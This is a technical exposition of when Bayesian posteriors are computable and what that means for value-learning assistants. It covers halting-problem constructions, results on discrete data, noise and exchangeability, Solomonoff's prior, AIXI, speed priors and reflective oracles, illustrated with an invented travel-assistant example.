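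The change affects only the digits produced after program N stops, which now come from a random number with a smooth density. Over the first eighth of the interval from 0 to 1, this density climbs from 2/3 to 4/3. It stays there until 1/2, falls back to 2/3 over the next eighth, and stays at 2/3 until the end. The slopes match at both ends of the interval, so copies of the curve join smoothly when the model repeats them at a finer scale.

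The resulting posterior is continuous everywhere, and each conditional probability is infinitely differentiable in x. The new density equals the old one on three quarters of the interval, so the earlier argument still works with slightly different numbers. Therefore, no program can compute the posterior on any set of observations whose probability exceeds 11/12.

Smoothness doesn't help because a program must also determine how precisely to read x. If program N stops at step 1,000, the density has smooth ripples about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ wide, which can't be detected from 500 digits of x. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of the digit model, in which a patch that looks uniform may have a pattern at higher resolution. Deciding whether it does amounts to solving the halting problem.

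### A constructed example with a preference

The example below is invented, and no real system works this way. It uses the wave-shaped densities from the 2015 paper by Ackerman and colleagues. A travel assistant has clients numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each client prefers either comfort or speed, and each preference has prior probability 1/2. A client answers a question by moving a slider to a position z between 0 and 1.

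The assistant's choice model for client m depends on program m. If the program never stops, the slider position is uniform for both preferences and carries no information. If it stops at step k, the density is 1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πz) for a client who prefers comfort and 1 − cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πz) for one who prefers speed. Bayes' rule gives

P(comfort | m, z) = 1/2 if program m never stops

P(comfort | m, z) = (1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πz))/2 if it stops at step k

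For each client this posterior is a smooth function of z. Suppose client m leaves the slider at exactly 0. Since cos 0 = 1, the probability of comfort is 1 if program m stops and 1/2 if it does not. No program can compute this probability for every client, even to within 0.2.

The consequences depend on the decision. In the earlier booking problem, the assistant prefers the train whenever the probability of comfort is above 1/3, so it would book the train whether or not program m stops. But if the client is considering an expensive sleeper cabin that is worth buying only when that probability is above 0.75, the best choice depends on whether m stops.

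Real sliders have limited resolution. If this one reports ten binary digits, a reading of ten zeros means only that z is below 1/1024. That event has positive probability, and the assistant can compute the exact posterior for it by running program m for ten steps. If the program stops at step 3, the probability of comfort is about 0.9998. If it has not stopped before step 10, the probability is exactly 1/2, even if it stops later, because any wave that appears at step 10 or later completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and 1/1024, so its peaks and troughs cancel.

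The answer may change with a finer slider. If program m stops at step 500, a reading of all zeros leaves the probability of comfort at 1/2 for the first 500 digits, after which the probability rises quickly towards 1. The assistant can compute the exact posterior for every finite reading, but not the value these posteriors approach, and it can't tell whether a posterior that has stayed at 1/2 for a million digits will stay there.

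### How far the result reaches

The models in these proofs are contrived, and Roy calls the distribution "pathological" in his interview with MIRI. To build such a model for value learning, a designer would have to make a person's behaviour depend on whether arbitrary programs stop. The softmax choice models in the previous section don't do this. Freer and colleagues judge that QUERY covers nearly all situations that arise in practice, partly because most measurements contain noise, which the next section discusses.

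The theorems also assume infinitely precise data. A log file or sensor reading has finitely many digits, and it has positive probability under any model that could have produced it. No result in this section identifies a finite data set whose posterior is uncomputable. *A domain-theoretic framework for conditional probability and Bayesian updating in programming* (2025) builds a theory around the distinction between infinitely precise and finite data. It treats open sets as the observable events and develops a computable form of conditional probability for them.

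Real-valued observations are still a convenient idealisation, and a designer who uses them may plan to approximate the exact answer by conditioning on a small interval around the measured value. In well-behaved models, this approximation converges to the exact answer as the interval shrinks. But Freer and colleagues point out that no general method can determine how small the interval must be for a desired accuracy, since such a method would make all these posteriors computable. Shrinking the interval also makes QUERY slower, because fewer runs match the reading. About one run in a thousand matches with the ten-digit slider, and only about one in 10¹⁵ would match with fifty digits.

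## When does conditioning become computable?

The uncomputable posteriors in the previous section depended on measurements of unlimited precision and on models that encoded halting times, but most evidence about preferences is simpler. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is computable for three kinds of observation: values from a list of separate possibilities, measurements whose likelihood is a density that a program can evaluate, and measurements blurred by smooth, independent noise. Freer and Roy show the same for repeated observations whose order carries no information.

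All of these results assume that a program can sample from the prior. Later work in the same framework, such as *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency* (2025), also starts from a computable prior.

### Choices from a menu

When observations are discrete, such as a choice between a train and a flight or a star rating, a single routine can compute the posterior for every model in which each possible observation has positive probability and a program can tell which one occurred. The unknown preference can be almost anything, including a real number or a whole function.

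The second requirement excludes the earlier model that picks either a random rational or a random real, because no finite number of digits shows that the observed number is a particular rational.

Ackerman and colleagues give two proofs. The first applies Bayes' rule directly. A program divides the probability that the observation and the preference occur together by the probability of the observation. Because the observation has positive probability, the program eventually finds a positive lower bound on the denominator, which it uses to calculate how accurately it must compute both probabilities. If the denominator could be zero, the search for a lower bound might never end.

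The second proof uses rejection sampling, the method behind QUERY. This method runs the model repeatedly, with fresh randomness each time, until the simulated choice matches the real one. If a run matches with probability p, the probability of exactly n failures before the first match is p(1 − p)ⁿ. These probabilities sum to 1, so the procedure stops with probability 1, after 1/p runs on average. The number of failures is independent of the successful run, so the preference from that run is an exact sample from the posterior.

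A systematic search can use this sampler to compute a posterior probability with an error bound. The sampler's randomness is a sequence of coin tosses, so a program can try every finite sequence and record the result whenever the sampler stops. For the travel assistant, suppose sequences with total probability 0.57 have led to "comfort" and others with total probability 0.41 to "speed". The posterior for comfort must then lie between 0.57 and 0.59. The unresolved probability, here 0.02, shrinks towards zero as the search continues, because the sampler stops with probability one.

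The same method works when the preference is a real number. Suppose a trip is worth θ to a client, where θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the alternative is worth 1/2. Under softmax with β = 4, she picks the first trip with probability

P(pick | θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−4(θ − 1/2)))

Averaged over θ, this probability is 1/2 by symmetry. If she picks the first trip, the posterior probability that it really is the better one for her is

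P(θ > 1/2 | pick) = 2 × ∫ P(pick | θ) dθ, with θ running from 1/2 to 1

= ½ × ln((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 0.717

Rejection sampling would keep about half of its runs, and θ would be above 1/2 in about 71.7% of those.

### Errorless choosers and ties

A client who never makes mistakes picks the first trip only if it is at least as good as the second, so after one such choice, the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 rises to 1. Her choice switches between trips at θ = 1/2, and no program can compute a function at a jump like this. But with a uniform prior, θ equals 1/2 with probability zero, so a program that compares θ with 1/2 digit by digit finishes with probability one. Ackerman and colleagues make the same point about a step function applied to a normally distributed number.

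Exact ties become a problem when they have positive prior probability. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.2 to θ being exactly 1/2 and spreads the other 0.8 uniformly, and the client tosses a fair coin when the trips are tied. If she picks the first trip, the correct posterior probability that it is strictly better is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A program that simulates her by comparing θ with 1/2 never finishes when they are equal, because no finite number of digits can confirm that two real numbers are the same. Each run has a 20% chance of never finishing. Abandoning the slow runs would remove every tie and give a posterior probability of 1 instead of 0.8.

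In this example, the designer can fix the problem by making the tie a separate case. The program first samples whether the client is indifferent, which has probability 0.2, and records the result, so it doesn't need to test for equality.

This solution is not always available. In one invented set of clients, θ for client i is 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ if program i stops at step k, and exactly 1/2 if it never stops. A program can compute each θ to any accuracy by running program i for long enough. The assistant serves client i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, without knowing which client it is. Every client is errorless and takes the first trip in a tie, so a client takes the first trip exactly when her program never stops. The probability of this is 1 − h, where h is the uncomputable halting probability from the first section.

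If program 1 clearly loops forever, the posterior probability of client 1 after this choice is 0.5/(1 − h), which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. A single choice between two options can therefore make a posterior uncomputable. This doesn't contradict the positive result, because no program can simulate these clients' choices.

With softmax choice, a program never has to establish that two utilities are exactly equal, because nearly equal utilities give nearly equal choice probabilities. The program simulates a choice by comparing the choice probability with a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the two are equal with probability zero. Softmax also gives every option positive probability. If the model instead assumes an errorless client, a record in which the client picks the first trip on Monday and the second on Tuesday has probability zero under the uniform prior, and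 Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

### Measurements with a density

Response times can show how strongly a person prefers one option. Suppose a client with a strong preference takes half a second on average to decide, and one with a weak preference takes two. If the times follow exponential distributions, the densities at t seconds are 2 × exp(−2t) for the strong preference and 0.5 × exp(−0.5t) for the weak one.

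Any exact time has probability zero under both hypotheses, but Bayes' rule also works with probability densities. At 1.5 seconds, the density is about 0.100 under a strong preference and 0.236 under the other hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a strong preference falls to 0.100/(0.100 + 0.236) ≈ 0.30.

For a general prior, the rule replaces these sums with integrals:

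P(preference in B | x) = ∫ over B of p(x | y) dP(y) / ∫ over all y of p(x | y) dP(y)

Here x is the measurement, y the preference, P the prior and B any set of preferences. Ackerman and colleagues prove that this posterior is computable if the density p(x | y) is positive, bounded and computable as a function of both x and y.

The bound on the density lets the program control its error. At any stage, the program has explored only part of the prior. If the preferences it has left out have total probability 0.001 and the density is at most 2, those preferences can add at most 0.002 to either integral. Without a bound, a tiny unexplored part of the prior could dominate the result.

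A bound M also allows another form of rejection sampling, in which the program draws a preference y from the prior and accepts it with probability p(x | y)/M. In the response-time example, M can be 2. The program then accepts a strong preference with probability 0.050 and a weak one with probability 0.118, so it needs about 12 draws per accepted sample. A more precise clock increases the number of draws with QUERY, but not with this method.

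The previous section's digit model shows why the density itself must be computable. Its density is positive and bounded, always between 2/3 and 4/3, but evaluating it for program n requires knowing whether program n stops.

A measurement that can be simulated may still have a density that cannot be computed. The density is the derivative of the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a result at or below each value. In 1971 John Myhill constructed a computable function whose derivative is continuous but uncomputable. A designer who uses a normal, exponential or gamma distribution avoids this problem because the density has a known formula, but a step-by-step simulation of how people reach decisions may have no such formula.

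The density also doesn't have to describe everything about the client. Suppose her preferences cover thousands of possible trips, but her response time depends only on how much better the chosen trip is than the alternative. If the density of the response time given that difference is bounded and computable, a program can compute the posterior for all her preferences together. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* presents a language with conditioning operators only for restricted settings like this, because a general operator is impossible.

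### Noise in the measurement

Continuous movements, such as dragging a slider or reaching for an object, usually include some noise. Suppose a client aims for position u, and the sensor reports x = u + e, where e combines her hand tremor and the sensor's error. If e has density p, the density of x given u is p(x − u).

Ackerman and colleagues show that the posterior given x is computable if the noise has a bounded, computable density and is independent of both the intended position and the preference. This holds even when the posterior given the exact position u is uncomputable.

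A modified version of the previous section's slider shows how noise helps. Bend the slider into a dial, so that positions 0 and 1 coincide, and keep the same densities: flat if program m never stops, and with waves 2⁻ᵏ wide if it stops at step k. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ flattens these waves. If the noisy reading is exactly 0 and program m stops at step k, then

P(comfort | m, reading 0) = (1 + exp(−2π² × 4ᵏ × σ²))/2

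With σ = 0.01, the probability of comfort is 0.94 if program m stops at step 3. If the program is still running after six steps, the probability is within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1/2, whatever happens later, because the noise smooths out every narrower wave. Running the program for six steps is therefore enough to compute the posterior to that accuracy, and any higher accuracy takes a known, finite number of further steps.

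The noise density must be computable too, but smoothness can guarantee this. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that if a computable function is twice continuously differentiable, its derivative is computable. So noise with a sufficiently smooth computable distribution has a computable density. In the MIRI interview, Roy compares the effect of noise on conditioning with a result by Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, who showed that the long-term statistical behaviour of dynamical systems can be uncomputable but becomes computable with a small amount of noise.

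Real noise may depend on preferences. For example, a client who cares little about the answer may move the slider more carelessly. The result for independent noise does not cover this case, but the result for densities does if the designer can supply a bounded, computable density for each preference.

The first result applies to a rounded reading, because the reading is one of a list of separate values, provided the exact position falls on a rounding boundary with probability zero. Rounding error is not independent noise, since the exact position determines it.

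### Why adding noise is no general cure

If noise makes conditioning computable, a designer could add a little noise to a noiseless model and then reduce it until the error is negligible. In the dial example, the posteriors converge to the noiseless answer as the noise decreases. The table gives the probability of comfort at a reading of 0 for several noise levels.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.0001 | No noise |
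|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program stops at step 3 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Program stops at step 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Program stops at step 500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Program never stops | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

For a program that stops at step k, the answer is within 0.01 of the noiseless one only if σ is below about 0.032 × 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 500, that limit is roughly 10⁻¹⁵².

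No program can choose a small enough σ for every client. If one could, its choice of σ for client m would put an upper limit on k. We could then run program m up to that limit, and if it was still running, we would know that it never stops. This would solve the halting problem. Ackerman and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding normally distributed noise to the digit model. The posterior converges as the noise shrinks, but no program can calculate how small the noise must be to reach a given accuracy.

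In some models, a designer may be able to prove a bound. Softmax, for example, is a noisy version of errorless choice, and in the example with θ uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 rises from 0.717 at β = 4 to 0.965 at β = 40 and 0.997 at β = 400. It is always less than 1.39/β below the errorless value of 1, so β = 1,400 keeps the error below 0.001.

The designer could also keep the noisy model and give up on the noiseless answer. The posterior is then computable, but it may lead to a different decision. In the previous section, a sleeper cabin was worth buying only if the probability of comfort was above 0.75. At a reading of 0, for a client whose program stops at step 10, the cabin is worth buying under the noiseless model but not under the model with added noise of σ = 0.01.

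### Repeated choices

The remaining result uses exchangeability, a pattern across many observations. Suppose an assistant records whether a client takes the train or a flight on each trip, and gives the same probability to any two records that differ only in their order. The assistant is then treating the sequence of trips as exchangeable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that for Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea, exchangeability expresses what an observer knows, not a physical property of the sequence.

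In 1931 de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no observations behaves like repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Here the bias is θ, the client's long-run share of train trips. The assistant can have a rule for predicting the next trip without ever stating a prior for θ. A standard rule, known as Pólya's urn, is

P(next trip is by train) = (a + number of train trips)/(a + b + number of trips)

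where a and b are positive numbers. With a = b = 1 and seven train trips out of ten, the probability is 8/12, or 0.667.

*Posterior distributions are computable from predictive distributions* (Freer and Roy, 2010) shows how to turn a program for such a rule into one that computes the posterior for θ. The new program starts from the real record, simulates the next choice, adds it to the record and repeats. These simulated choices are also exchangeable, and their long-run share of train trips has exactly the posterior distribution of θ.

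The program uses the probabilities of short runs, because it has no way to determine how long a simulation must be to estimate this share accurately. The chance that the next k trips are all by train equals the posterior average of θᵏ, which is 0.667 for k = 1, 0.462 for k = 2 and 0.330 for k = 3. In an earlier paper, *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009), Freer and Roy prove that a distribution between 0 and 1 is computable if and only if a program can compute all of these averages. The program can then approximate the probability that θ lies in a given range by averaging a suitable polynomial in θ.

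For Pólya's urn, the posterior also has a formula. After seven train trips out of ten, it is Beta(8, 4), which gives probability 0.887 to θ being above 1/2. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) notes that for yes-or-no data like these, the posterior depends only on the counts. The same ten trips in any other order would therefore give the same posterior.

The method extends well beyond yes-or-no data. Suppose the client can name any city as a destination. One common rule predicts a new city with probability 1/(n + 1) after n trips, and otherwise a repeat of a randomly chosen earlier trip. The distribution behind this rule, a Dirichlet process, has no fixed list of cities. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the exchangeable result covers many such models, often ones with no conditional density.

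However, the predictive rule must be computable, which exchangeability alone does not ensure. For example, suppose the earlier rational-or-real model tosses its coin once and then draws a sequence of numbers from the chosen source. The sequence is exchangeable and easy to simulate from the start, but predicting the second number from the first requires knowing whether the first is rational.

For value learning, knowing θ is also not enough to know what the client wants, because θ is only a share of her choices. If she chooses by softmax with β = 4 and takes the train 2/3 of the time in the long run, a train is worth about 0.17 more to her than a flight. With β = 1, the difference would be about 0.69.

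The order of choices may also matter, because a client's tastes can change, and in a cooperative game she may make her first choices to inform the robot. Such a record is not exchangeable, but a finite record of choices from finite menus is still discrete. By the first result, the exact posterior is computable if a program can simulate the client's behaviour and the record has positive probability.

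## What happens when the hypotheses include every program?

The positive result for finite records of choices assumes that each simulation of the person eventually produces a choice. A designer who has no idea what kind of process drives the person's behaviour might include every program as a hypothesis. Some of those programs run for ever without producing the next choice, and no algorithm can always tell which ones.

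### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all programs. It uses a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feeds it coin tosses in place of a program. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The length is in bits, and p counts only the bits that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x.

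Suppose 1 stands for a train journey and 0 for a flight, and a client has taken ten trains in a row. On one universal machine, a 20-bit program prints 1s for ever, and a 30-bit program prints ten 1s followed by endless 0s. Both programs fit the record, so their relative odds are still 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of more trains. These odds depend on the machine, because another universal machine could have a shorter program for the switch to flights than for endless trains.

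The prior is appealing because its predictions converge to the correct ones whenever a computable distribution generates the data, as Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If a forecaster who knew that distribution would make E errors on average, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a constant multiple of √E.

No program can compute M. If one could, a programmer could use it to print a sequence whose probability under M is impossibly low. At each step, her program estimates the probabilities that M gives to 0 and 1 as the next symbol. These sum to at most 1, so the program can always find a symbol whose probability is certainly below 0.6, and it prints that symbol. After t symbols, M gives the sequence a probability below 0.6ᵗ. But her program has some fixed length, say 500 bits, so M must give its output a probability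 of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, however long the output gets. These two bounds contradict each other once t reaches about 680.

### Levels of uncomputability

Leike and Hutter sort the versions of this prior using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from computable. The lowest level, Δ₁, contains everything a program can compute. The next, Δ₂, contains everything limit computable, meaning that a program can approach the answer through successive approximations. A program could compute these quantities exactly if it could consult a device that solves the halting problem. Δ₃ requires a stronger device, which solves the halting problem for programs that use the first device, and Δ₄ requires a stronger one still. An ordinary computer cannot approach answers above Δ₂.

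| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Probability of the next symbols, given the string so far |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| M, rescaled at each step so that the options sum to 1 | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Only the programs that print for ever | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

A program can approach M from below, just as it can approach the halting probability in the first section. A prediction is one value of M divided by another, so it is limit computable.

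The rescaling in the second row is necessary because M is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. The missing probability belongs to programs that print x and then nothing more. Removing these programs altogether, as in the third row, makes the problem harder. To check that a program prints for ever, one must establish for every n that it eventually prints n symbols. A halting device can settle any single n, but there are infinitely many. The negative results in the third row are for specially chosen universal machines.

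### AIXI

Solomonoff's prior only predicts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the environments ν whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and its belief is the universal mixture

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w_ν × ν(percepts | actions)

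The weight w_ν is higher for environments with shorter programs. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards under ξ.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then an environment could run the same program alongside the agent. It would give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture.

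AIXI follows its own policy, so it receives a reward of 0 at every step. It learns to expect this, and the value it assigns to continuing eventually falls below w. But every percept has been exactly what this environment predicts, so the environment's weight has not fallen, and deviating in it would earn the maximum reward from then on. Deviating is therefore worth at least w, more than continuing, so an optimal policy would deviate. This contradicts the assumption that the program computes an optimal policy.

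### Ties, and worlds that end

Some uncomputable quantities are limit-computable, which means an algorithm can produce a series of approximations that converges to the correct value. Uncomputability alone therefore would not stop an engineer from approximating AIXI. However, two features of AIXI's definition can keep it from being limit-computable.

The first is tie-breaking, which the travel assistant also faced when its two bookings were equally good. For AIXI, tie-breaking can raise the difficulty by one level, and an ε-optimal policy again avoids the problem.

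The second involves environments that may end. Under the original infinite-horizon definition, a reward counts only in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 for ever. An agent following this definition takes the second action, because the reward of 1 never occurs in an endless history. Leike and Hutter point out that this policy doesn't maximise expected reward.

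They replace the definition with a recursive one that counts each reward when it arrives. For an environment ν, after a history h and an action a, the value is

W(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) × Σₑ ν(e | h, a) × (γₜ × reward in e + Γₜ₊₁ × W(h, a, e))

Here γₜ is the discount on the reward at step t, Γₜ is the sum of all discounts from t onwards, and W(h, a, e) is the value of continuing after percept e. Rewards are never negative, so including later rewards never lowers the total. A program can therefore approach the total from below, and dividing by the probability of the history so far gives a limit-computable value.

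The table shows the lowest level at which Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable policy exists.

| Setting | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, rewards up to a fixed last step | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| A known environment that never ends | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Δ₁ (computable) |

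For the original definition with an infinite horizon, they also prove that on some universal machines no limit-computable policy is optimal, or even ε-optimal for small enough ε. The evidence about ties is weaker. Ties can make an optimal policy a full level harder to compute in some specially built environments, but for the universal mixture in the first and third rows, the paper shows only that an exactly optimal policy is uncomputable.

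The difficulty comes from the mixture over all programs. The last row shows that planning far ahead is not the obstacle. With a discount of 0.9 per step, everything more than 51 steps away contributes less than 0.005 to the value, so a program can ignore it and still be ε-optimal for ε = 0.01.

### A method that never reports success

The limit-computable version of AIXI is the strongest positive result in the table for an agent that doesn't know its environment. To use it, a program would keep improving its estimates of every action's value and switch its choice only when another action looked better by more than ε/2. For any given history, the choice would change only finitely many times before settling on an action close to the best.

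But we can't tell when the program has changed its recommendation for the last time. It may recommend the flight for a billion steps, and then a long-running hypothesis may finally output a prediction that fits the record and favours the train. If we could compute a bound on how long to wait, the policy would be computable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which no such bound can be computed, because any policy within 1/9 of optimal, on a value scale from 0 to 1, would solve the halting problem.

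An assistant that has to book a trip by Friday would act on the estimate it has by then. The theorem guarantees that some amount of computation would have been enough, but it doesn't bound the loss from stopping on Friday. A safety argument that relies on ε-optimality would need such a bound.

### Goals other than reward

AIXI maximises a reward it receives from its environment, whereas Dewey's value learner averages over a pool of utility functions. This average gives each complete history h a single number, u(h) = Σ_U U(h) × P₂(U | h), so his agent maximises one utility function over histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions of this general kind.

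Some restriction on utility functions is necessary, because certain goals have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Dewey's utilities satisfy this because his histories stop at a fixed final step.

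The designer must also decide what the missing probability in a semimeasure means. On one reading, it is the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, so histories that stop early need their own utilities. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. They then assume the worst possible continuation, using the Choquet integral.

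The two readings can lead to opposite decisions. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time it is chosen, the sequence has a 1/2 probability of ending before the payment arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. If ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

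The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. If the utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, a program can approximate the best achievable expected utility from below. Under the death reading, this approximation can fail when rewards may be negative, because dying then spares the agent further losses and is no longer the worst outcome.

This result is of limited use to a value learner because an agent has to compare actions, and if a program can approximate two values only from below, either estimate may later overtake the other. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their result doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable version of AIXI. Dewey's u may also fail the condition, because if P₂ is a posterior from a universal mixture, it is limit computable but need not be lower semicomputable.

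### Approximations that never agree

Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders' standard reply is that any two versions converge as data accumulate, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and the standard reply is that computers can approximate it.

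Neth (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies undermine each other, because computable approximations do not always converge with one another. The argument uses Hilary Putnam's 1963 result. For any computable prior, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the prior assigns probability at most 1/2. The prior therefore never learns to predict this sequence, and it assigns the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Another approximation may fail on a different sequence and learn this one easily.

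In a much simplified example, two assistants each put half their prior on a client choosing between train and flight by tossing a fair coin. The first puts the other half on "always the train", and the second puts it on "train and flight in turn". After the client takes 20 trains in a row, the first assistant is 99.9999% sure that she will always take the train. The second has ruled out the alternating pattern, so it gives the next train a probability of 1/2, however many more she takes. As she takes more trains, the total variation distance between their forecasts of her whole future approaches 1. A serious approximation would include both of these patterns, but by Putnam's argument it would omit others.

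One response is to accept only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. These would converge, but they would all miss some of the same computable patterns, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to miss none. Another is to say that the agent's real beliefs are given by Solomonoff's prior, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs that no program can compute. Bayesians who see a prior as a personal starting point can accept the whole argument, since they never expected everyone to agree.

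The dilemma is most serious for a system with a deadline. If the data stay fixed and computing time grows without limit, every correct method of approximating the same version of M reaches the same predictions. But a system that must answer within a computable time limit, however generous, is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Two value-learning assistants with the same data and the same ideal prior could therefore disagree permanently about a client's values because their engineers approximated the prior differently.

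### Charging programs for their running time

The obvious program for Putnam's sequence runs the prior it defeats at every step, so it is at least as slow as that prior. This suggests giving up on slow patterns and trying to learn all the fast ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that divides each program's contribution by its running time:

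S(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x) over all programs p that print x

Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program that is 10 bits longer than another but 1,024 times faster therefore gets the same weight. The strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t.

Filan and colleagues prove that this prior still predicts well if a polynomial-time program can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor. If a forecaster who knows the true distribution has expected loss L over n predictions, the extra loss from using the speed prior is at most

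2D + 2√(L × D), where D grows no faster than a constant times log n

For example, suppose a 100-bit program determines a client's behaviour exactly and takes n² steps to print n choices. After a million choices, D is at most 100 × ln 2 + 2 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 97, so the assistant makes at most 194 wrong predictions. Solomonoff's prior does not penalize running time, so its bound is 139.

The speed prior partly answers the worry about approximations that never agree. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so the probability it gives to the first n symbols of any sequence falls toward zero as n grows. It can still learn sequences that are fast to compute, because their probability falls slowly. Two speed priors built on different machines would each make few mistakes on a fast deterministic pattern, so they would seldom disagree about the next choice.

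The main limitation is computing time. Filan and colleagues show that their prior is computable in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time. At 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a record of just ten choices would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Schmidhuber's original prior takes exponential time in general and polynomial time on sequences that are themselves fast to compute, but its guarantee covers only deterministic sequences. Filan and colleagues leave open how well it predicts random ones, which is a significant gap because people's choices look random to most models. The bounds also apply to a passive forecaster, whereas an assistant's actions affect what it sees next. Engineers have tried approximations that need less computation, including neural networks that learn to imitate a universal mixture, but the bounds do not automatically apply to them.

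### Worlds that contain other reasoners

All these learning guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses. Including every program ensures this only if the world is computable. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all the computable worlds is not itself computable, so a world that contains such a reasoner may not be among them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers. If two AIXI agents meet, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other.

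This problem arises directly in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a form of value learning. The human considers how the robot reasons when she chooses her actions, and the robot considers how she reasons when it interprets them. If both are ideal Bayesians, each needs a prior that assigns positive probability to the other's actual behavior.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described what became known as the grain of truth problem, which is to find a class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents come from that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recount a small solution for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do better if they both cooperate than if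 they both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen day or until another player defects, and then defects for ever. A player who expects her opponent to defect from day 10 does best to defect from day 9, which is another strategy in the class.

That class covers only one game and one style of play. The class of all computable strategies is far larger, but it lacks the required property, because the best response to a mixture of all of them may be uncomputable.

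### An oracle that may toss a coin

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, provided a solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output A with probability greater than p?" The programs may use randomness and consult the same oracle while they run. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

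This exception prevents the usual paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs A with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs A only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output A, and if it always answered no, the program would always output A, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is allowed.

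The oracle also removes both of AIXI's obstacles. If a program might never print anything, the oracle's answers distribute the missing probability among the possible outputs, so every hypothesis becomes a proper probability distribution. To choose between actions A and B, an agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs A with probability (value of A − value of B + 1)/2 does so with probability above 1/2. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

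Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies computable with such an oracle include all computable strategies, a mixture of the whole class, and a best response to that mixture, so the class contains its own ideal reasoners. In a known game repeated forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

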